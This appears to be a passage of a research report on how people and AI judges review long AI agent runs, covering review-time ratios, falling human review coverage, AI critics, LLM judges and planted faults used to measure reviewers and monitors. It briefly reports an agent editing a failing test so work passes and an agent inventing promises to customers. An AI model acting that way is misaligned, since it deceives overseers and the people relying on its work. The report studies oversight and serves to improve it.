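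To keep faulty work at 4% of accepted runs, the reviewer would have to catch 96% of faults in 100-step runs and nearly 99% in 300-step runs. That would probably take more time per step, so total review time could grow faster than the length of the run.

The example assumes that faults are independent, that agents never correct their own mistakes, and that reviewers never raise false alarms. Real faults tend to cluster, as they did in the software runs described earlier. For the same average number of faults, clustering leaves more runs with none, so the example may be too pessimistic. Self-correction would also leave fewer faulty runs. False alarms that affected correct and faulty runs equally would reduce the number of accepted runs, but not change the share of them that are faulty.

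Wang and colleagues studied self-correction in 95 failed runs, most of them from the Who&When collection described earlier. In 72% of these, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. An AI model made these annotations. More importantly, the sample excluded runs in which an agent fixed its mistake and succeeded, so the results don't show how often agents correct themselves.

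The median first fault appeared 18% of the way through the run. Early steps are not necessarily riskier, because the annotators looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure, and the first of several faults tends to come early.

### Review times for work that takes hours or days

The best measurements come from GDPval, the set of professional tasks described earlier. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes, or 27% as long, to grade it for the first time. Monitoring software recorded the grading times, but the completion times are estimates. A grader's first review included reading the request and any reference files, so it should include the time needed to understand the task. However, graders judged deliverables against one another and often disagreed, so 109 minutes isn't the time needed for a reliable verdict.

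Patwardhan and colleagues used these times to estimate how much an expert would save by trying a model first and redoing the work if the result wasn't good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

Here *M* is the model's working time, *R* the review time, *H* the time an expert needs alone, and *w* the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to a human's. For GPT-5, *w* was 39% and *M* was about 4.5 minutes. The total is about 360 minutes, and the expert finishes 1.12 times as fast as she would alone.

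If she instead kept asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one was good enough, she would finish 1.39 times as fast as by doing the task herself. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a person, but nearly all of that speed advantage was lost to review and failed attempts. With GPT-4o, whose work graders preferred only 12.5% of the time, repeated attempts would take her more than twice as long as doing the task herself.

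Even with a perfect agent that finished instantly, an expert who spent 109 minutes reviewing each deliverable would be only 3.7 times as fast as before. If review time grows in proportion to task length, this limit is the same for tasks of any length.

The calculation leaves out the harm from faulty work that the expert accepts, which can be severe in some fields. Patwardhan and colleagues also think it undervalues repeated attempts, because the expert would improve her instructions and review faster as she got to know the task. Better models also need fewer attempts. But models won less often on longer tasks, so a user may have to redo long tasks more often even if review takes the same share of the time.

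PaperBench involves longer work, but its grading times are less precise. Starace and colleagues report that grading one attempt can take an expert tens of hours, though their cost comparison assumes 12. Their marking schemes contain 8,316 requirements, or about 416 per paper, each designed so that an expert who knew the paper could check it in under 15 minutes. Grading an average attempt would take 104 hours if every requirement took the full 15 minutes, while a 12-hour total would allow less than two minutes for each.

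The table uses 48 hours as PaperBench's task length because the machine learning PhDs in its human comparison worked for that long. But they didn't finish, and their best attempts at the three papers in the comparison averaged 41%. A full replication would take longer, so the ratios in the last two rows may be too high.

| Work | Task length | Review time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, average used for the speed estimates | 404 minutes | 109 minutes | 0.27 |
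| GDPval, average from another table in the paper | 569 minutes | 109 minutes | 0.19 |
| PaperBench, assumption in the cost comparison | 48 hours | 12 hours | 0.25 |
| PaperBench, low end of "tens of hours" | 48 hours | 20 hours | 0.42 |

The four rows cover only two sets of tasks, and the ratio for each depends heavily on the estimate used. The graders also did different jobs, since GDPval's ranked finished deliverables and PaperBench's worked through a long checklist. The table therefore can't show a trend across task lengths. A quarter is a plausible starting point for the example of 10,000 verdicts, but it could be too high for six-minute tasks and too low for forty-hour ones. A better study would record review times for short and long tasks of the same kind, with the same reviewers and accuracy standard.

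Completion times are also expensive to measure for long tasks. To get three successful attempts at a forty-hour task, METR would have to pay for at least 120 hours of work. Its human times are already uncertain, and both numbers in the ratio are likely to become less certain as tasks get longer.

### When output outgrows review

A company can respond to a shortage of review time by hiring reviewers, delaying work or checking less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month.

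Output per developer roughly doubled by April 2026. Because more developers were also contributing, the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
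| Pull requests with a human review that included a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

If these shares apply to the same months as the growth in volume, about nine times as many pull requests went without any human review, and about two thirds more received a human review with a comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. A reviewer may read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment, but the pattern suggests that close review grew only as fast as the number of reviewers.

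He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures can't rule out worse code, because they miss undiscovered faults and the researchers had no data on outages or on how hard the code was to maintain.

AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received slightly more human comments. So people still scrutinized AI code when they reviewed it, even though the company as a whole relied less on human review.

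The study also did not examine multi-hour agent runs. Developers opened about 1.5 pull requests per active day before the mandate and about three at the end, when the median pull request changed 61 lines. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

Public projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations involved in AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, both before and after agents became common. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently the heaviest users of automation, the review rate fell from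 about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already low in early 2024, so part of their gap predates coding agents.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than pull requests from humans. Reviewers could still be in short supply, because changes that nobody reads get no comments.

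AI review doesn't clearly solve the shortage either. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace of review. Teams may adopt AI review because they are already struggling, so the result doesn't show that it fails to help. One company, StrongDM, has gone further and told its agents that people must not review the code.

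### Half a million lines that nobody could read in time

Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, his program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that parallel agents translated all 535,496 lines in about two days. A person would have had to read about three lines a second, day and night, to keep up.

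Each change went through two adversarial reviews before the agents saved it. When the translation was finished, none of it would compile into a working program. Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing roughly 1,600 compiler errors.

Compiling shows that code follows the rules of the language but not that it does the right thing. To check the new version's behavior, Sumner could use Bun's existing tests. They were written in TypeScript, a language Bun runs, so they worked on both the old and new versions. The old program also provided a standard for what the new one should do. These are unusually good conditions for judging a long job without reading the code, and developers had already written the tests over the previous years.

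The billing migration also had existing tests and an old version to compare with. But the tests didn't cover enough months, and the agent edited a test that failed. Tests can replace reading only to the extent that they cover what matters and the agent can't weaken them.

Real use provided a further check. Sumner wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had used the Rust version since a release on June 17 and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found convincing evidence that it contained the new version. This is evidence that the port works in everyday use, but it is weak evidence about rare faults, because three weeks is a short time and Claude Code may not use all of Bun's features. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and disclosed this in his post.

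### How much review a reliability target requires

A company may not have to review every run if it can tell which ones are likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures what share of an agent's work people have to review for the agent and reviewers together to reach a chosen level of reliability.

They first run the agent on cases with known answers and record how confident it says it is in each. They then try different confidence thresholds. The system accepts answers above the threshold and sends the rest to a person. If *u* is the share accepted without review, *a* the share of those that are correct, and *h* the share of reviewed cases that end up correct, the overall reliability is

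*ua* + (1 − *u*)*h*.

They choose the cheapest threshold that reaches the target reliability on one set of cases, then test it unchanged on a separate set. The agent qualifies only if the lower end of a confidence interval for its reliability reaches that target.

The result depends on whether the agent is less confident when it is wrong. In an invented example, two agents are each right on 73 of 100 cases, and a person who gets 95% of cases right reviews the 30 cases each agent is least confident about. The first agent's 30 include 20 of its 27 mistakes, so 7 mistakes go unreviewed and overall reliability reaches 91.5%. The second agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so its 30 include only about 8 mistakes and reliability reaches about 80%.

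Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%.

Both shares are large for a gain of three to four percentage points. If reviewers corrected every mistake they saw, sending them about 12% of GPT-5.4's cases at random would raise its average reliability to 76%. Part of the difference comes from requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to reach the target. Imperfect reviewers or uninformative confidence ratings would also increase the review needed.

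These figures are shares of cases, not hours. If the same shares applied to 10,000 eight-hour tasks with two-hour reviews, GPT-5.4 would need 7,840 hours of review and Sonnet 5 would need 5,920, compared with 20,000 for reviewing everything. The saving might be smaller, because cases an agent is unsure about may take longer to judge. Somebody would also have to establish the right answers for the 750 test cases first, which would take 1,500 hours even at two hours each.

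With this method, researchers can either measure how often reviewed cases end up correct or assume a figure. If they assume one, they can report the lowest figure at which the agent would still qualify, which a company could compare with its own reviewers' record. If those reviewers approve half of the faulty work they see, as in some of the experiments described earlier, sending them more cases may not be enough to reach the target.

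Agents cost more to test when people can interrupt them. When review happens only at the end, researchers can try every threshold on the same saved runs. But a correction partway through may change everything the agent does afterward, so researchers have to run or simulate the task again for each rule about when to intervene. Finding a good rule would therefore also cost more for longer tasks.

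## What makes reviewers better, and what does it cost?

AI critics help reviewers find more faults, but they also report faults that don't exist, and reviewers who trust an assistant repeat some of its mistakes. Models can also judge a whole run by themselves, though the best one in a recent test rejected 28% of the correct work in the hardest cases. Independent tests and planted faults look more useful for multi-hour runs, but most of the evidence for them in this report comes from automated judges. The studies with human reviewers mostly used short pieces of work, such as code snippets and exam questions.

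### AI critiques

An AI critic is a language model that reads a piece of work and lists possible faults for the reviewer. In the billing migration, it might point out that the agent divided the monthly price by 30. The engineer would then only have to check that claim against a single line of code.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues found that critiques helped paid labelers find more flaws in a model's answers without taking much longer. The increase was largest for minor flaws, but the number of serious flaws they found also rose. Labelers left most of the critiques they used unedited, either because the critiques were good or because the labelers didn't look closely.

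OpenAI later trained CriticGPT, a critic for code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code, typically for about 50 minutes. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT and reported fewer nonexistent ones, though still more than unaided reviewers did. Their main contribution was therefore to remove some of CriticGPT's false claims.

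McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Part of this gap is probably due to selection, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. McAleese and colleagues also warn that their code samples were short and don't represent the work of future agents.

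An AI assistant can make reviewers worse when it is wrong. In a fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw the assistant's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the cases the assistant got wrong. Showing raters two contrasting outputs seemed to reduce this problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging with an AI that is usually right, also concludes that it is hard to give these people useful help.

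Experts miss many of an AI's errors even when their job is to look for them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had made wrong on purpose. They caught 44% of the wrong ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They changed their own ratings in only 17% of instances when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong.

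One possible remedy is to have a second critic criticise the first. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this on exam questions. In one set of maths questions, people were right 53.1% of the time when they judged an AI's answers and 56.3% when they judged its critiques of answers. If the sample was 128, which would fit those percentages, the extra round of critique produced only four more correct verdicts.

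Results from code review are less encouraging than CriticGPT's. In an experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed code with or without a ChatGPT review as a starting point. The AI review strongly influenced what they did, but it didn't help them find more high-severity problems or save time. A newer or specially trained critic might do better. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reports that developers in public projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from people. The developers may have ignored some good AI suggestions, but someone still had to read the ones they didn't adopt.

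Tests of such aids on agent work have been small. In *DiscoveryAgent*, eight researchers looked for 36 planted errors, with or without AI auditors. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve people tried the interface that saved time without improving accuracy.

### Judges that read the whole run

An LLM judge is a language model that gives a verdict on another model's work, so it could replace a human reviewer or select which runs the reviewer checks. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models as judges of recorded office and design work on a computer, done by people rather than agents. A typical recording had 121 steps, but the tasks were not long, since the 850 recordings total 166 hours, or about 12 minutes each.

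To make faulty examples, annotators wrote pairs of instructions that differed in one important requirement and recorded themselves carrying out both. The researchers then swapped the instructions. In one example, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows somebody drawing a pentagon, then colouring and exporting it as requested. The work looks finished and competent even though the shape is wrong. When the researchers withheld the instruction, one model called 98.9% of the recordings successful.

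The table covers the 528 hardest cases, on which three other models had given at least 6 wrong verdicts out of 24. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct work that a judge accepts and the share of faulty work that it rejects, so a judge that accepted everything would score 50%. A judge either received the whole record at once or used tools to open selected parts of it.

| Judge | How it read the record | Faulty work accepted | Correct work rejected | Balanced accuracy |
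|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | With tools | 10.0% | 28.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 19.3% | 43.6% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | With tools | 10.3% | 34.4% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All at once | 15.3% | 30.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With tools | 24.6% | 23.3% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | With tools | 34.6% | 24.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 38.5% | 6.2% | 77.6% |

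Tools helped GPT-5.5 a lot, made almost no difference to Gemini and hurt Qwen. Judges with tools had to choose which screenshots to open, and GPT-5.5 opened about 12 per recording while Qwen opened 6. Without tools, judges saw a picture of every step, but at low resolution. Either approach could miss an important detail. Lù and colleagues can't say which difference explains these results, because the software around the model also changed. Qwen scored 71.6% with one such program and 51.2% with another.

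Reading the record did matter, since a judge that saw only the instruction and the last screenshot scored 49.1%, no better than chance. But judges had trouble with unwanted side effects even when they had the full record. Claude Opus 4.7 approved a recording in which a message went to an all-staff channel, though nobody had asked for that. A judge with the same weakness could approve the billing migration despite the broken reminder job.

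The judges' false alarms would also take up a reviewer's time. Suppose GPT-5.5 screens 100 runs, 90 of them correct, and makes errors at the same rates as on the hard cases. It would reject 9 of the 10 faulty runs and about 25 of the correct ones, so roughly three quarters of its rejections would be wrong. The problem would be smaller on the easier cases, where its balanced accuracy was 92.6%.

GPT-5.5 with tools cost about $0.40 per recording. Human review took about three hours per recording, spread over several passes, according to the company that supplied the annotators. The reviewers still couldn't resolve their doubts about 327 of the 850 recordings that were supposed to match their instructions, and the researchers excluded them from the examples of correct work.

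Judges seem to do worse on real agent runs. In the software runs that Rahman, Kim and colleagues used to test models, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the runs that contained a mistake, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 55% of those without one. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% of the runs with a mistake and 17% of those without. These judges had to say whether the run contained a mistake, which is somewhat different from judging whether the work matched the request.

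### A small model that points to the mistake

Rahman, Kim and colleagues also trained a small model, Scout, to label every step of a run as correct or incorrect. For runs with a mistake, most of Scout's training reward was the share of correct steps it labeled correct multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it labeled incorrect. A model that approved every step would get none of this part of the reward, but it would have gotten half if the researchers had averaged the two shares instead.

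Scout located mistakes better than much larger models did, measured against people's labels on 258 runs it had not seen in training. It also did so on biology runs, although it had been trained only on software and terminal work.

Second, they had Scout choose the best of several attempts at the same task. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on 89 terminal tasks with five attempts each, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on 500 software tasks with about three attempts each. Using Gemini 3.0 Flash to choose instead gave 77.4% on the software tasks, so Scout's lead there was three tasks out of 500.

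No human reviewer used Scout in either test. An engineer might find the wrong divisor faster if Scout pointed to step 14, or she might check step 14 and never read as far as step 190. Choosing the best of several attempts is also easier than deciding whether one is acceptable. If every attempt at the billing migration has the wrong divisor, the best of them still isn't acceptable.

### Smaller parts and independent tests

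An engineer can also make the work easier to judge by splitting it into parts before the agent starts. She could have it move the invoice calculation first and compare the results with the old code before it connects the new payment provider. If the amounts differed, she would have fewer changes to search. But planning the parts takes time, and faults can arise between them, such as when one part sends amounts in cents and another reads them as dollars.

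This approach comes from ordinary software engineering and depends on parts that make sense on their own, which the steps of an agent's run often don't. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three computer science undergraduates completed a round of training and then looked for wrong steps in 50 failed runs. Their agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people), was only 0.538.

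A reviewer can also use a rubric to judge each requirement separately. *EverydayBench* (2026) tested automated judges on agents' answers with planted mistakes, such as a changed number or a swapped citation. Of 472 mistakes, a judge with a single prompt caught 80.7%, one that used only a rubric caught 83.1%, and the full system, which also checked the evidence behind the answers, caught 90.7%. The full system wrongly flagged 11.7% of unaltered answers. There is no such figure for the two simpler judges, so the full system may have caught more mistakes partly because it flags answers more readily. The experiment also doesn't show whether a rubric would help people find more mistakes.

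An independent test is one that someone other than the agent writes, preferably before the run, and stores where the agent can't change it. For the billing migration, a script could compare a full year of invoices from the old and new code. This test would have caught the wrong divisor, and the agent couldn't have edited the expected amounts. It would also supply the diagnostic evidence that participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues often failed to produce.

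*From Prose to Properties* (2026) provides the closest measured comparison, using 553 faults planted in the recorded evidence for research claims. A program with explicit checks caught all of them, while two LLM judges with the same evidence caught 342 and 319. Sometimes a judge found a different defect and missed the planted one. The researchers had set aside 360 of the faults during development, so tuning to known examples doesn't fully explain the program's perfect score. But the engineer would have needed a separate test to catch the dead reminder job, and tests can also be too strict, as some were in SWE-bench Verified.

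### Planting faults to measure a reviewer

A company can measure how much its own reviewers miss by planting faults in some of the work they review and counting how many they approve. None of the aids above provides this measurement. Software engineers have long used this method, which they call error seeding. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray scans that security staff check.

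In an invented example, a company plants one fault in each of 40 finished agent runs and mixes them with ordinary work. Reviewers approve 14 of the 40, so the estimated false approval rate *p* is 14/40, or 35%. For *n* runs, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

This gives 35% plus or minus 15 points, or 20% to 50%. With 400 runs and the same rate, the interval would narrow to between 30% and 40%, but reviewing them at two hours each would take 800 hours instead of 80. The formula assumes the verdicts are independent. If four reviewers judged ten runs each and differed in skill, the true uncertainty would be larger.

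The formula doesn't work when reviewers approve none of the faulty runs, because it gives an interval of zero width. An exact calculation puts the upper limit at

1 − 0.025^(1/*n*),

which is about 9% for 40 runs. So even a perfect score in this test would be compatible with a reviewer who approves one faulty run in twelve.

The company also needs to include runs it knows to be correct. If the reviewers reject 65% of the faulty runs and 8 of 40 correct ones (20%), only the 45-point difference is evidence that they can tell faulty runs from correct ones.

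*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that a catch rate can mislead unless it is compared with how often the judge flags clean runs. Mohammadi planted faults in the runs of a simulated customer support agent and had an LLM judge read only the request and the final reply. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of four kinds of fault. None of those faults had changed the reply, so the judge couldn't have detected them, and it flagged clean runs just as often. When he told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of those four kinds and none of 100 clean runs. But it then missed most of the promises that the agent had invented in its reply.

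Planted faults also have to resemble the ones agents make. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were harder for people to catch, and more severe on average, than the natural errors in their comparison set. Omissions may be especially hard to catch. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the AI reviewers caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. He didn't measure false alarms, which would also add up when a company combines several AI reviewers.

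If reviewers know that somebody is planting faults, they may check more carefully than usual. The measured detection rate would then be higher than the rate for ordinary work, but continued planting could also keep reviewers careful. Somebody must then keep a reliable list of the planted faults and remove them before the work is used.

Researchers have planted faults in agent work to test whether they get caught, including by human reviewers in *Looks Fine to Me* and *DiscoveryAgent*. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies report the share of planted flaws that both their automated monitors and their staff miss. It notes that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has already planted failures in real agent trajectories to test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording whether real defects are found during review,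 before release or after release. This method doesn't require planting flaws, but it can't count defects that nobody discovers.

### Does human review only add delay?

If reviewers take hours and still miss many faults, a company might do better without them. The best experimental support for this view comes from a randomised trial at Yale, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025). More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took 26 minutes on average, either without AI or with one of 13 models, and experts graded the results out of 7.

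On analytical tasks that needed no outside tools, people without AI averaged 3.52. People with AI averaged about 4.35, no matter how good their model was. The models' own answers improved steadily from the weakest model to the strongest, and the best models averaged above 6. People therefore improved on the weakest models' answers but scored lower with the strongest models than those models did alone.

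The trial doesn't measure review directly, because participants were using a chatbot to produce work rather than reviewing a finished agent run. They also earned a fixed amount per task plus a bonus for a grade of 5 or more, which gave them no reason to aim for a 6. But their average was below 5, so many would have earned more by submitting a strong model's answer unchanged. Average grades are also a poor measure of rare, serious faults, since a model could average 6 and still occasionally make a mistake that a reviewer would need to stop.

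Extra review can cause delay. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) examined a company's use of an AI reviewer that cost $0.48 per pull request. Most developers considered such tools beneficial, but there was no conclusive evidence that the reviewer saved time. According to a summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), developers acted on many of the AI's comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average.

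One reply is that reviewers often lack what they need. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, that people can intervene usefully only if they understand the agent's limits, can see what it does and can control it. For example, a reviewer who can pause the agent also needs to be able to tell when to do so. They recommend that organisations assign oversight only along with the time, training, authority and expertise it requires. This would make review more expensive, so it answers the objection only if reviewers then catch enough additional faults to justify the expense.

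A company can work out whether review saves more time than it takes. Suppose 10 of 100 agent runs are faulty and each review takes two hours. Reviewers who catch 40% of the faulty runs find four in 200 hours, or one per 50 hours. If an independent test raises the catch rate to 80% without adding time, they find one per 25 hours. If catching a faulty run saves 40 hours of repairs, review takes more time than it saves in the first case and less in the second, before counting time lost to false rejections.
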